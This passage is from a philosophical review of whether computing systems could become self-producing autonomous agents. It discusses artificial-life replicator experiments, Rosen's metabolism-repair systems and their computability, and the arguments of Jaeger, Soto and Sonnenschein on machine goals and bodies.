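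Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random programs instead. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, and in their main programming language only ten of these are instructions. Four instructions move a pair of pointers, two add or subtract 1, two copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and two make loops. In each round, or epoch, the computer did the following:

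1. It paired programs at random.
2. It joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes and ran it, up to a fixed limit.
3. It cut the string in half and returned both halves to the soup.

Instructions and data share the same string, so programs can rewrite themselves and their partners. The researchers didn't score or select programs. But if a program happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes into its partner's half, the soup gains a second copy of the program, which can do the same to another partner.

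In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers then varied the conditions, again with 1,000 runs of each kind:

| Starting soup | Length of run | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 16,000 epochs | About 40% |
| Random programs | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one hand-written replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |
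| Random programs, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |

The short runs suggest that replicators were rarely present at the start. The runs without mutation show that random changes to bytes weren't necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

Some of the same researchers revised this explanation in July 2026. The original experiment detected replicators only after they had taken over, so it couldn't separate their first appearance from their spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a new detector that tests each program directly. It runs the program against random partners for several generations and checks whether the descendants still have the same bytes. They compared the soup with simply generating programs at random:

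| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the number 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

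The number 64 helps because it can set the pointers exactly one program's length apart, ready for copying.

The soup does about six times better than uniformly random bytes, but the best random mixture needs about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. The comparison slightly favours random generation because people who knew the language chose the best mixtures, though making half the bytes instructions doesn't take much insight. Random generation also replaces whole programs at once, so Knierim and colleagues tried changing only one byte in 200 at a time. This took 1.9 million programs with the best mixture, still fewer than the soup needed, and 950 million with all bytes equally likely.

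They also tested whether replicators form by combining smaller pieces already copied in the soup. They cancelled any interaction that would combine pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under strict limits, but didn't take over. On this evidence, interaction explains how replicators spread but isn't needed to explain how the first one arises.

This makes the experiment weaker evidence for premise 3. The first replicator seems to be short enough to turn up by luck. It would have been an example of compounding if it had needed a long series of smaller successes, each building on the last. At a rate of 1 in 29 million random programs, about 1 starting soup in 220 would contain a replicator. That roughly fits how rare early takeovers were in 2024, although the two experiments used different versions of the language.

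Experiments in another language, SUBLEQ, support the same conclusion. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, and the shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator. No replicator arose in either language after billions of executions, but when the researchers added one by hand, its copies often took over. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal, though probably not by itself.

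These replicators are also much smaller than von Neumann's estimate of millions of parts, largely because the computer does the constructor's work. No replicator has to build the interpreter, the program that carries out its instructions. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (Fischbacher, 2025) points out how much this assumes. To run a loop, the interpreter has to search back along the string for the matching start, which a simple chemical machine could hardly do. The model also doesn't explain what supplies the energy to run programs.

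### Whether complexity keeps rising

Change continues after replicators take over. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor, they saw several generations of replicators. Early ones wrote a few bytes at a time, and later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. In one run of the main experiment, zeros spread through the soup after the first replicator appeared, until a new family of replicators took over. Fischbacher compares this process to a disease followed by immunity.

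These are real improvements, but they are improvements in copying. In several other systems, simple replicators won:

- On another real processor, the 8080, the replicators seemed always to consist of the same two bytes repeated. Nothing more elaborate replaced them.
- In Coreworld, an earlier system, replicators of two instructions often took over. A more complex replicator that the researchers added by hand died out.
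- In Walter Fontana's experiments, where functions acted on other functions, the whole population often turned into the function that returns its input unchanged.

A long-lasting rise in complexity would be hard to detect with the measure that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use. It is the entropy of the soup's bytes minus the average number of bits per byte that remain after compression. Random bytes score about 0 because they have high entropy but don't compress. A soup full of copies of one program scores high because copies compress easily. The measure is good for detecting takeovers, but the score can be high even when every program is simple. It also can't exceed 8 bits, the maximum entropy of a byte, so it couldn't record unlimited growth.

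Researchers use the term open-ended evolution for evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli looked for it in 1953, in what may have been the first experiments on artificial evolution. He used a row of 512 cells containing numbers. Each number copied itself to a cell as many places away as its value, and a rule decided what happened when two numbers landed on the same cell. Groups of numbers formed that could reproduce only together, and some of those groups could repair themselves.

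In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) report that Barricelli's worlds with a single collision rule produced such groups but not open-ended evolution. Activity lasted longer when different parts of the row had different rules. This suggests that a uniform world can limit growth, but it doesn't show that varied rules would sustain activity indefinitely.

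The soup is uniform too, since the same interpreter runs every program. It won't run out of new programs, because there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible strings of 64 bytes. But each program can only do a few kinds of things, such as move pointers and change or copy bytes in two short strings. The soup fails López-Díaz and Gershenson's test for open-endedness because the interpreter fixes what a program can sense and do, and success always means getting copied.

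But this can't be the whole explanation, because the laws of chemistry are also fixed, and life has become more complex under them. One difference is that cells build their own interpreters. A gene has no effect until ribosomes and other molecules read it. Cells make these molecules from genes, so evolution can change how cells read genes. A program could in principle contain an interpreter for a new language, but 64 bytes leave very little room for one.

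Fixed resources may limit complexity in another way. The soup has a fixed number of places, all the same size, and a program can spread only by overwriting others. An ability that doesn't help with copying brings no advantage, and the bytes it takes up may interfere with copying. Larger strings would leave more room for such abilities, but the abilities would still bring no advantage.

Avida gives its organisms a reason to grow more complex by rewarding them for calculations. Barricelli had a similar idea, and wrote that genes need "some toy bricks to play with". He made pairs of his number organisms play a board game for the right to reproduce, and their strategies improved. But in both cases a person chose the task, so the organisms became better at something that mattered to the experimenter.

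Selection may also be weaker in a physical system. Fischbacher shows that the common assumption that the fastest replicator drives out the rest can break the laws of thermodynamics. He imagines two mirror-image molecules, each of which helps to form more of its own kind. Both can also break down into the same ingredients. The more common one breaks down more often, so the mixture ends up with equal amounts of each. This reasoning applies to systems that can reach a balance, and it may be of little use when there are very many kinds of molecule. Where it applies, a better replicator can appear without replacing its competitors.

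Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list how much complexity can arise in such systems as an open question. The experiments so far show bursts of improvement and several cases of levelling off. None shows the continuing growth that would make premise 3 a safe assumption about computing systems.

### From complexity to autonomy

A pond is a counterexample to Premise 4, the claim that a computing system would eventually act for itself if it kept growing more complex. The pond contains many species of bacteria, along with algae, insects and fish, so it is more complex than any one bacterium in it. A single bacterium qualifies as an agent, but the pond, like the forest mentioned earlier, doesn't seem to respond to threats as a whole.

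A defender of premise 4 could reply that the number of parts is the wrong measure. Von Neumann defined complexity by how involved an object's "purposive operations" are, and by that definition a bacterium might be more complex than a pond. But this makes the premise nearly circular, because a system must already have purposes to have purposive operations, and the premise was supposed to explain where a machine's purposes would come from.

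The replicators in the soup also have little of what makes a bacterium an agent. The experimenters decide where each program begins and ends by cutting the joined strings in half. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used one long string instead, a replicator was a stretch of bytes with no boundary of its own. A replicator does change its partner, which is arguably a simple way of acting on its surroundings, but its copying loop has no step that detects and corrects damage.

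The "immunity" that Fischbacher describes doesn't supply that step, because it is a property of the population. Programs that tolerated zeros replaced programs that didn't, without any program having to detect a problem. A bacterium that swims away from a poison, by contrast, responds within its own lifetime. Bacteria acquired this ability through natural selection, so evolution can produce agents from things that aren't agents. It may do so again if machines ever have to compete to keep themselves running.

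Which abilities the machines gained would then matter more than how complex they became. A program in the soup could become far more elaborate without gaining any process that maintains what it depends on. The interpreter runs all programs without needing anything from them and never wears out, so no program benefits from maintaining it.

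## Whether a computation can produce itself

The replicators in the soup copy themselves, but they don't make the interpreter that runs them. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that every machine has this kind of limit. In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, he argued that an organism makes all its own catalysts and that no machine can be organized this way. If he was right, premise 2 is false, because a computing system could never have processes that sustain one another as an organism's do.

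### Rosen's metabolism-repair systems

Rosen borrowed the terms "material cause" and "efficient cause" from Aristotle. The material cause of a loaf is the dough, and its efficient cause is the baker. In a cell, sugar is a material cause, and the enzyme that converts it is an efficient cause. *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson, 2024) treats efficient causes as equivalent to constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense.

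Enzymes decay, so a cell has to replace them, and whatever makes the replacements decays too. If every maker needed a separate maker, the list would never end. Rosen bent the list into a loop:

```
f(A) = B    metabolism, f, turns food, A, into products, B
Φ(B) = f    repair, Φ, turns products into new f
B(f) = Φ    the products, B, also turn f into new Φ
```

Here is the same loop as a diagram, with each maker written on its arrow:

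```
A ──f──> B ──Φ──> f ──B──> Φ
```

The system produces all three of its makers, f, Φ and B, and only the food comes from outside. Rosen called such a system closed to efficient causation and held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way.

*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* describes a chemical version with three interlocking cycles. Two outside ingredients, S and T, join to form ST with the help of a catalyst, STU. Because STU eventually breaks down, and growth would dilute it even if it didn't, another process makes more of it using a third ingredient, U. That process needs its own catalyst, and the loop closes if STU also helps to make it.

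It is harder to see how B can be both a product and a maker. If only one recipe turns flour into bread, anyone who has the flour and the bread can work out the recipe. Similarly, if only one repair process, Φ, could turn B into f, then B and f together determine Φ. López-Díaz and colleagues point out that Rosen implicitly assumed this one-to-one match, and that it is a strict condition.

### From closure to "not a machine"

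A Turing machine is an idealized computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. It can carry out every general kind of computation that anyone has devised. Rosen called a process simulable if a Turing machine could calculate its result and then halt. He called a system a mechanism if all its models were simulable. In outline, his argument runs:

1. An organism is closed to efficient causation.
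2. If it were a mechanism, it would have a largest model containing everything there is to know about it.
3. It would also be fractionable, meaning that it would split into separate parts whose models add up to the model of the whole.
4. A closed system can't split in this way. B is both a product and a maker, so separating those jobs creates a new part that needs its own maker, and the endless list returns.
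5. Therefore an organism isn't a mechanism, and some of its models aren't computable.

Few people dispute step 1. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, call it uncontroversial that organisms must generate their own catalysts. But *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) notes that closure doesn't follow from Rosen's mathematics. It is a hypothesis that biologists have to test on particular organisms.

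### Steps 2 and 3: the largest model and the separate parts

Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, reject both of Rosen's claims about mechanisms. Against step 2, they imagine a grid of cells, like the Game of Life, whose starting pattern makes it work as a Turing machine. The largest model of the grid covers every state that every cell could be in. A second grid with the same rules and a random starting pattern has the same largest model, but it almost certainly doesn't work as a Turing machine. The largest model therefore leaves out how the system is organized, which is what Rosen's argument is about.

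Against step 3, Chu and Ho prove that taking a model apart is not the reverse of combining models of separate parts. For example, a lamp might be red or blue and bright or dim. Measuring its colour and brightness identifies its state completely, but colour and brightness aren't two pieces of the lamp. Chu and Ho show that this mismatch occurs in every finite system with more than three states, including ordinary machines.

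This second objection is weaker than the first. Aloisius Louie, a student of Rosen's, complained that an earlier paper by Chu and Ho had altered Rosen's definitions. Their definition of a combined system in this later paper is also questionable. It adds together the states of the parts, so two dice would have 12 states, although they can land in 36 ways. The example of the two grids doesn't depend on that definition. Chu and Ho conclude that Rosen's theorem might be true but is unproven.

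### Step 4: the endless list

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, accept the loop and deny that it is a problem for computers. They write it in lambda-calculus, a notation for functions that can express anything a Turing machine can compute. In lambda-calculus the same expression can be a function in one place and an input or a result in another, as Rosen's f, Φ and B need to be. Substituting his equations into one another leaves only f and the food:

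```
f = Φ(B)
  = (B(f))(B)              because Φ = B(f)
  = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))      because B = f(A)
```

Let G be the operation that turns any x into ((x(A))(x))(x(A)). The last line is then f = G(f), so f is a fixed point of G, meaning that G leaves it unchanged. For example, 2 is a fixed point of "halve it and add 1". In lambda-calculus every expression has a fixed point, and a standard operator called Y finds one. f = Y(G) therefore solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from f. A short, finite program can describe the endless list in step 4, because ordinary recursion produces such lists.

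Mossio and colleagues present this f only to prove that a solution exists, and it is a poor model of metabolism. To work out what this f does, a computer must first work out what f does, so it never produces a result.

Rubin and colleagues use that weakness to defend Rosen. They argue that the lambda-calculus solution fails under his requirement that a computation halt. They add that checking whether an arbitrary system achieves closure in finite time amounts to solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this for every program.

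The halting problem doesn't make any particular endless process uncomputable. A program that counts upwards forever is computable. Rosen's three equations also have solutions that halt. Programmers have long written programs that ignore their input, print their own code and stop. If f, B and Φ are all the same program of this kind, each equation holds and every run finishes. Programmers have also built relays in which one program prints a different one, which prints another, until the last prints the first. Programs that ignore their input, which stands for food, are poor models of metabolism, but they show that computations can produce one another in a circle and still halt.

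Other defenders argued that the loop is impredicative, meaning that it defines something in terms of a collection that includes the thing being defined. "The tallest person in the room" is a harmless example. *Naturalizing relevance realization* also uses this property to argue that agency isn't computational. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are circular but not impredicative. They also point to System F, a well-known impredicative logical system whose functions are all computable. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey made the argument in 2006 but accepted in 2008 that impredicative definitions need not be uncomputable.

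### Adding time

Korbak, in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects to an assumption behind the whole argument, that a model of life can leave out time. Hens come from eggs and eggs come from hens. This sounds paradoxical only if "hen" and "egg" have no dates attached, because each egg comes from an earlier hen. Rosen's equations can have dates too:

```
B tomorrow = f today, applied to A today
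f tomorrow = Φ today, applied to B today
Φ tomorrow = B today, applied to f today
```

Nothing in this version depends on itself, so a computer can start with some f, Φ and B and calculate one day after another. This removes the regress in step 4. It also fits biology, since a cell's enzymes today came from the enzymes it had yesterday.

Someone has to supply the program's values for the first day. Rubin and colleagues regard such simulations as finite pieces of an infinite causal chain. But a new bacterium also starts with a full set of working enzymes, which it gets from the cell that divided to make it, so needing a starting state doesn't distinguish the program from the organism.

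López-Díaz and colleagues adopt Korbak's time steps but keep Rosen's conclusion. They represent a cell as a group of simple machines that exchange information, and argue that the group does something no Turing machine can. In their example, each machine counts how often a catalyst has worked and retires it after a set number of uses. This doesn't support their claim, because one ordinary computer could imitate the whole group by running the machines in turn and drawing random numbers where the model calls for chance. A group could exceed a Turing machine if it received uncomputable information, but counting catalyst uses doesn't provide any.

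### What Rosen's defenders can still say

The best defence of Rosen begins with the point that he needed to show only that at least one model of an organism is uncomputable, not that every model is. A successful simulation therefore doesn't refute his claim, and his sympathizers have made simulations themselves. In *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández, Cárdenas and colleagues simulated a simple metabolism-repair system on a computer.

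Defenders can also say that critics solved an easier problem. In Rosen's scheme, B makes Φ because of the one-to-one match between them. The lambda-calculus version and the program that prints itself both let B be any function that fits the equation. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, another computer version, treats A, B, f and Φ as single molecules in one pathway, though Rosen meant them to cover a cell's whole metabolism. Cárdenas and colleagues complain of this kind of confusion about how Rosen achieved closure.

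The complaint about the match is fair, but it isn't enough to defend the theorem. In 2006 Letelier, Cárdenas and others used simple arithmetic to construct an example that satisfies Rosen's own condition. A computer can do that arithmetic, so a system that is closed in the strict sense can also have a computable model. They tried to construct a similar example from a small metabolic system and failed, so it remains unclear how easily real chemistry meets the condition.

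The weaker claim, that an organism has some uncomputable model, depends entirely on Rosen's proof, in which steps 2 to 4 are all in doubt. Even if it were true, it would do little to distinguish organisms from computations, because no computer can answer some questions about computations either. For example, the Game of Life runs on any laptop, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary pattern in it will eventually die out.

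Mossio and colleagues think a full model of life might be uncomputable for other reasons. The fluid inside a cell moves continuously and perhaps chaotically, while a digital simulation proceeds in separate steps and can drift from what it simulates. That would limit how accurately a computer could predict a particular cell, but it wouldn't prevent a computing system from having a loop of its own.

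### Simulating a maker and making something

Rubin and colleagues claim that an algorithm can't fully capture how an organism produces the conditions for its own existence, though they don't deny that computers can simulate some aspects of living things. Their claim conflates whether a computer can simulate self-production with whether the simulation produces anything. Computers can simulate self-production, at least in simple cases.

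The second is harder because some simulations do what they simulate and others don't. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) repeat the philosopher John Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Self-production can resemble either case. A program can write another program, but simulating a cell as it builds a membrane doesn't produce a membrane.

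Rosen made a similar distinction. He held that a true model of a system must have efficient causes that match the system's own. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, the head that reads the tape, and no one has built a Turing machine that makes its own head. Mossio and colleagues agree with him that in this strict sense life is "definitely not computable". A simulation turns the system's efficient causes into symbols on the tape. When three programs write one another in a circle, each is an efficient cause within the circle, but all three run on a processor that none of them made.

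Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published the first computer model of autopoiesis in 1974. In their grid world, a catalyst turned loose particles into links, the links joined into a membrane around the catalyst, and new links replaced those that decayed. But as Rubin and colleagues point out, the catalyst came from outside the system. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) attributes such failures of closure to autopoietic systems being uncomputable. A simpler explanation is that the modellers wrote no rule for making the catalyst. They could have added one, and the computer would have run it.

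Randall Beer's work on the Game of Life gives a cleaner test, because the glider, a pattern of five "on" squares, gets no catalyst from outside. At every step, two of its squares turn off and two others turn on, so it constantly replaces its parts. It is reasonable to say that the glider produces itself within the grid.

The grid exists as electric charges in memory chips, and a processor applies the rules to every square. A simple version of the program does the same amount of work whether the grid contains a glider or is empty. If a memory chip starts to fail, the glider can't repair the chip or move its own pattern to a better one. The glider depends on the computer, but deleting the glider doesn't harm the computer.

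A defender of the glider could reply that the grid and its rules are the glider's physics, and that organisms don't maintain the laws of physics either. This is a good reply if the aim is to study self-production in a miniature world. It doesn't support premise 2, because, unlike the laws of physics, computers need maintenance.

An argument by Mario Villalobos has the same problem. He argues that a Turing machine can determine its own behaviour in Maturana's sense because its organization forms closed loops of feedback. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) replies that such loops aren't enough, because computers don't build themselves.

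### The program and the machine

So far "computation" has mostly meant a program, but premise 2 is about a computing system, which can also mean the physical machine. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) distinguish being a computer from being something a computer can model. Engineers can use equations to predict what a Watt governor will do, but the governor itself only spins and moves a valve. In the same way, a computer is a physical object that heats up and wears out, whatever program it runs. They also note that proofs of undecidability all rely on some form of infinity, such as an endless tape, and that nobody has shown that these proofs apply to physical things.

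Suppose engineers built an automated factory that replaced all its own parts, including the computers that controlled it:

```
program → robots and machine tools → chips → program
```

The program directs the robots, the robots make chips, and the chips run the program. The factory's computations would therefore help to renew the hardware they run on, which the glider can't do. If the factory also made everything else it used to make things, it would be closed to efficient causation. Such a factory isn't a machine in Rosen's sense if his theorem is true, but it may be one if the theorem is false. Either way, the theorem doesn't show that engineers couldn't build it.

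Rosen did make that further claim, writing in a later book that "there is no algorithm for building something that is impredicative". His reasoning seems to be that engineers assemble parts with separate jobs, whereas the parts of an organism have several jobs at once. But engineers often give one part two jobs. In many rocket engines, for example, the fuel cools the nozzle before it burns. Engineers also don't have to assemble a closed system in its closed state. They could build the first set of robots and chips by hand and let the factory make the replacements, much as a parent cell supplies a new bacterium with its first enzymes.

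Even writers who deny that programs can have minds allow that other kinds of machine might. Bishop and Nasuto argue that consciousness depends on a metabolism-like physical organization rather than abstract computation, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness. Searle held that "only a machine could think", by which he meant brains and anything with equivalent causal powers. Self-production is a different property from consciousness, but the same reasoning applies. If self-production depends on what a system physically does, then proving that a program can't produce itself leaves open whether a machine can.

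For the physical machine, Rosen's endless list becomes a practical problem. Chip factories print circuits using machines that contain lasers, lenses and chips. Other factories make those parts, with tools that also wear out. Rosen's definition would require the system to make all of these tools, while closure of constraints allows more outside help. Under either definition, engineers would have to find out how many different tools the loop needs and whether the machines could make them as fast as they wear out.

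## Whether a machine could have a body and goals of its own

Even if engineers built a factory that replaced all its own parts, they would have built it to make something, so its goals might still be the engineers'. Premise 4 requires the goals to belong to the machine.

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger doubts that a machine built with anything like today's technology could have a body and goals of its own. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, he argues that organisms differ from algorithms because they manufacture themselves, do not separate software from hardware, and live in a world where most problems have no clear definition. He uses "algorithm" to mean any automatic procedure with precisely defined steps, even one that runs forever, does many things at once or includes chance.

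### Making oneself and having goals

Jaeger's argument from self-manufacture has five steps:

1. An organism continually makes its own parts.
2. It dies if it stops, so staying alive is its most basic goal, and nobody gave it that goal.
3. Staying alive requires suitable action, such as swimming towards food, so the organism's other goals arise from the basic one.
4. People supply an algorithm's instructions, its data and the target it works towards.
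5. An algorithm therefore always acts on someone else's behalf.

He thinks machine learning makes step 4 harder to see. A language model can seem to have picked up aims by itself, but people chose its training text and gave it the task of completing sentences. The model also uses no energy to keep itself in existence, since people can store it, erase it and load it again.

Step 2 is not quite right. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die. Jaeger says in a footnote that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so for offspring or relatives. But then evolution gave the salmon a goal that serves its genes rather than its own survival. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) accepts Richard Dawkins's description of people as survival machines for their genes, and points out that the biology behind it is uncontroversial. If a goal that came from outside always belonged to someone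 else, organisms would have no goals of their own either.

Shepherds deliberately bred border collies to herd sheep, but the urge to herd still belongs to the dog because of how its body and brain work now. A defender of Jaeger therefore could not rule out a machine having its own goals just by replying that engineers, unlike evolution, have intentions. Steps 1 to 3 also derive an organism's goals from its present organization, which implies that a machine with the same kind of organization would have its own goals no matter who built it. The argument is therefore a reason to deny that algorithms that people maintain have their own goals, but not to deny that a machine that maintained itself would.

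In an interview with Sheffield, in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, Jaeger goes further: "you cannot make an organism. The organism has to make itself". An organism does maintain itself, but people can help start one. Xenobots, for example, are tiny moving robots that researchers build from living cells. *A Matter of Time* explains that nobody programs them in the usual sense, because their behaviour comes from the way the cells organize themselves. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest asking which parts of such a system engineers designed, which parts it produced itself and which parts its own activity has changed. Even for a machine that people built, the answers can change during its life.

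Jaeger accepts that a computer can emulate autopoiesis but denies that present AI systems are on the way to having it. They have computational complexity, meaning that they go through a great many steps, and nobody can predict the result without following every one. They lack organizational complexity, in which the parts of a system build and restrict one another. Adding parameters or data increases the first without producing the second. This is a good argument against any version of premise 4 that relies on complexity alone.

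### Software, hardware and robot bodies

Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run any program. Jaeger argues that cells have no such separation. Their genes code for many of the proteins that read the genes. A new protein must fold into the right shape, and the genes do not specify how. Folding depends on the acidity, salts and other molecules inside the cell, which the whole cell has to regulate. Following the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, Jaeger thinks this close connection between code and matter makes self-manufacture possible.

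In Jaeger's view, putting an algorithm in a robot doesn't by itself connect the algorithm to the world. People have to supply the sensors that turn events into symbols and the motors that turn symbols into movements, whereas an organism grows its own sense organs and muscles. Bishop and Nasuto similarly criticize what they call "tin-can robotics". They compare a robot to the man in Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which he answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. On this view, sensors and motors only pass symbols in and out of the room. Bishop and Nasuto hold that meaning depends on bodily states such as hunger and pain.

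Their main concern is meaning and experience, but the comparison with hunger also matters for autonomy. A hungry animal has to eat or its brain will stop working. A robot's low-battery warning doesn't have the same role if people will recharge the robot, or can switch it on again a year later. This difference comes from how the robot is maintained, and it would shrink if the robot had to make its own parts.

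Separating software from hardware is also a design choice. The Watt governor has no software, so avoiding the separation does not make a machine autonomous. Cells can also read code from elsewhere. Drug companies put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which then make insulin. Jaeger could fairly reply that the gene does nothing until a cell reads it, using machinery the cell made. But engineers could build that kind of loop while keeping software and hardware separate in every computer. A machine tool can turn a file describing a gear into a metal gear. If the gear goes into the factory's own machinery, software has changed the factory's hardware without any chip rewiring itself.

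Jaeger's *The Cyborg Myth*, first given as a talk in February 2026, answers this proposal with a version of Rosen's endless list. Software might run the factory that makes the computers, but something still has to make the factory's machines. Jaeger says the list stops only when someone imposes functions from outside. Cells avoid such a list partly through their internal environment, which no single component contains.

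A factory could in principle also close the loop by making all the tools it needs. It can have an equivalent of the cell's internal environment. Chip-making needs very clean air at a steady temperature, which fans and filters maintain throughout the room, and chips control the fans. To show that such a loop is impossible, Jaeger would need to identify a tool that the factory could never make. He observes that nobody has a design for such a factory, but this is a weaker argument.

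In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, he lists what engineers would need:

- a computing architecture from which a system's own goals could arise
- a way of computing that remains flexible without strictly separating software from hardware
- materials that a system could reconfigure much more freely than today's

Field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits software can rearrange within limits the manufacturer sets, are among the best existing examples of configurable hardware. Jaeger doubts that engineers will meet these needs soon, if ever. That is a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible.

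*Dalek* shows how much a system can change in software alone. Its machines repair themselves and, over several generations, replace their own rules. However, they rely for part of this work on an outside general-purpose AI model that they don't produce. Jaeger's description fits this system well, but it doesn't show that a system with machine tools would have the same limits.

### A world of undefined problems

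Jaeger takes his distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point and goal and a finite set of possible steps. In a large world, information is scarce or misleading and most problems are not defined in this way. An organism has to work out what is relevant before it can solve anything.

Jaeger argues that no algorithm can work out for itself which features of a situation matter. Those features must be specified before it can search for a solution. Finding them would take another search, which would need its own limits, and so on without end. He says that even a bacterium escapes this regress, and that an algorithm never faces it because people have already defined everything in its world.

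But he explains the bacterium's success by saying that it evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins. It responds to certain chemicals and ignores countless others, so it inherits a way of picking out what is relevant and doesn't have to work one out. Training can give a machine something similar. Algorithms that control something physical also encounter things their designers didn't describe. For example, a self-driving car will skid on black ice even if its software has no variable for it.

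OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks on their own, though research rarely comes with a complete list of possible steps. This casts doubt on Jaeger's prediction that algorithms would remain unable to deal with ambiguity or use common sense. People use a fixed alphabet to write about badly defined problems, so a defender of Jaeger couldn't show that the agents' tasks are well defined just by pointing out that the agents only rearrange a fixed set of tokens.

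Jaeger also says that because an algorithm doesn't have to keep itself alive, nothing is relevant to it. This may well be true of present systems, but it repeats the argument from self-manufacture, so the distinction between small and large worlds adds little to the case against a self-maintaining machine.

### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

A well-known thought experiment seems to show that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of. The computer scientist Hans Moravec described it in 1988 and the philosopher David Chalmers in 1995. In it, a person's neurons are replaced one by one with devices that do the same job. If everything keeps working after each replacement, the mind should survive too.

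Jaeger compares replacing a brain's neurons one by one to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as they rotted. A plank has a fixed shape and job, but a neuron maintains itself, responds to hormones and neighbouring cells, and behaves differently depending on its past. Nobody could list in advance everything its replacement would have to do. The Athenians could also work on the ship in dry dock, while a living brain has to keep running during every replacement. Finally, the mind might disappear suddenly at one particular swap.

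These objections show that the thought experiment doesn't prove its conclusion, but they don't prove the opposite, since nobody has done the experiment and found that the mind disappeared. The thought experiment also requires more than premise 4 does, because an artificial neuron would have to copy whatever the original did, while a self-sustaining machine wouldn't have to copy any organism.

Jaeger leaves some room for an artificial agent. He accepts that there may be living things with "utterly alien chemistries", and says only that today's metal and silicon technology seems too rigid. He also predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

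### History and materials

In 2025 the biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein answered Hossaini's warning about self-reproducing machines in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*.

One of Soto and Sonnenschein's arguments is that an organism comes from another organism, whereas a flame can start wherever the conditions are right. Each organism has its own history and that of its evolving lineage. Evolution also creates possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand. For instance, when fish evolved swim bladders, bacteria gained a new place to live. Soto and Sonnenschein contrast this with physics, where researchers can specify all of a system's possible states in advance.

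If an agent had to have an organism for a parent, the first cell could not have been an agent. A series of machines that rebuilt themselves could also start a new history. If chemists assembled an exact copy of a natural bacterium molecule by molecule, it would swim away from poison just as well as the original. Whether a particular bacterium has this ability depends on its present structure, although history explains how bacteria came to have it.

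Soto and Sonnenschein also argue from what they call the "radical materiality" of life. A hammer can be made from various materials and still drive nails, but they say an organism's functions are inseparable from its DNA, proteins and membranes. They suggest that agency must be inseparable from these materials too.

An example they use for another purpose counts against this. Ice fish lack the red blood cells that most vertebrates use to carry oxygen, which instead travels dissolved in the fluid part of their blood. This shows that the usual material for a function may not be the only one, though it doesn't show that silicon could support an agent. All known organisms also share a common ancestor, so they give little indication of what else might work.

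A better version of the argument from materials is that a system can maintain itself only if it can rebuild its parts from what is available, under conditions it can create. Most proteins fold by themselves in the watery interior of a cell, whereas making chips takes furnaces and extremely pure silicon, so a self-maintaining system may be much harder to build from chips than from proteins. But this limit depends on manufacturing methods, which people can change.

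Soto and Sonnenschein also ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's actions had succeeded. The question is reasonable for a chess program, which is not harmed by losing. For organisms, they partly answer it by citing the anatomist Xavier Bichat, who observed that rocks and planets do not fall ill. Organisms can, because they need to keep themselves alive. By the same standard, a machine that maintained itself could break down in a way that was bad for the machine, even if its creator no longer cared.

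### Chance and responsibility

The physiologists Denis and Raymond Noble also responded to Hossaini. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, Noble and Noble (2025) compare databases and computers to the paper in a book. If the book contains a mistake, people blame the writer and not the paper. Noble and Noble argue that only agents carry responsibility, and that an agent must be able to make creative choices and anticipate the choices of others.

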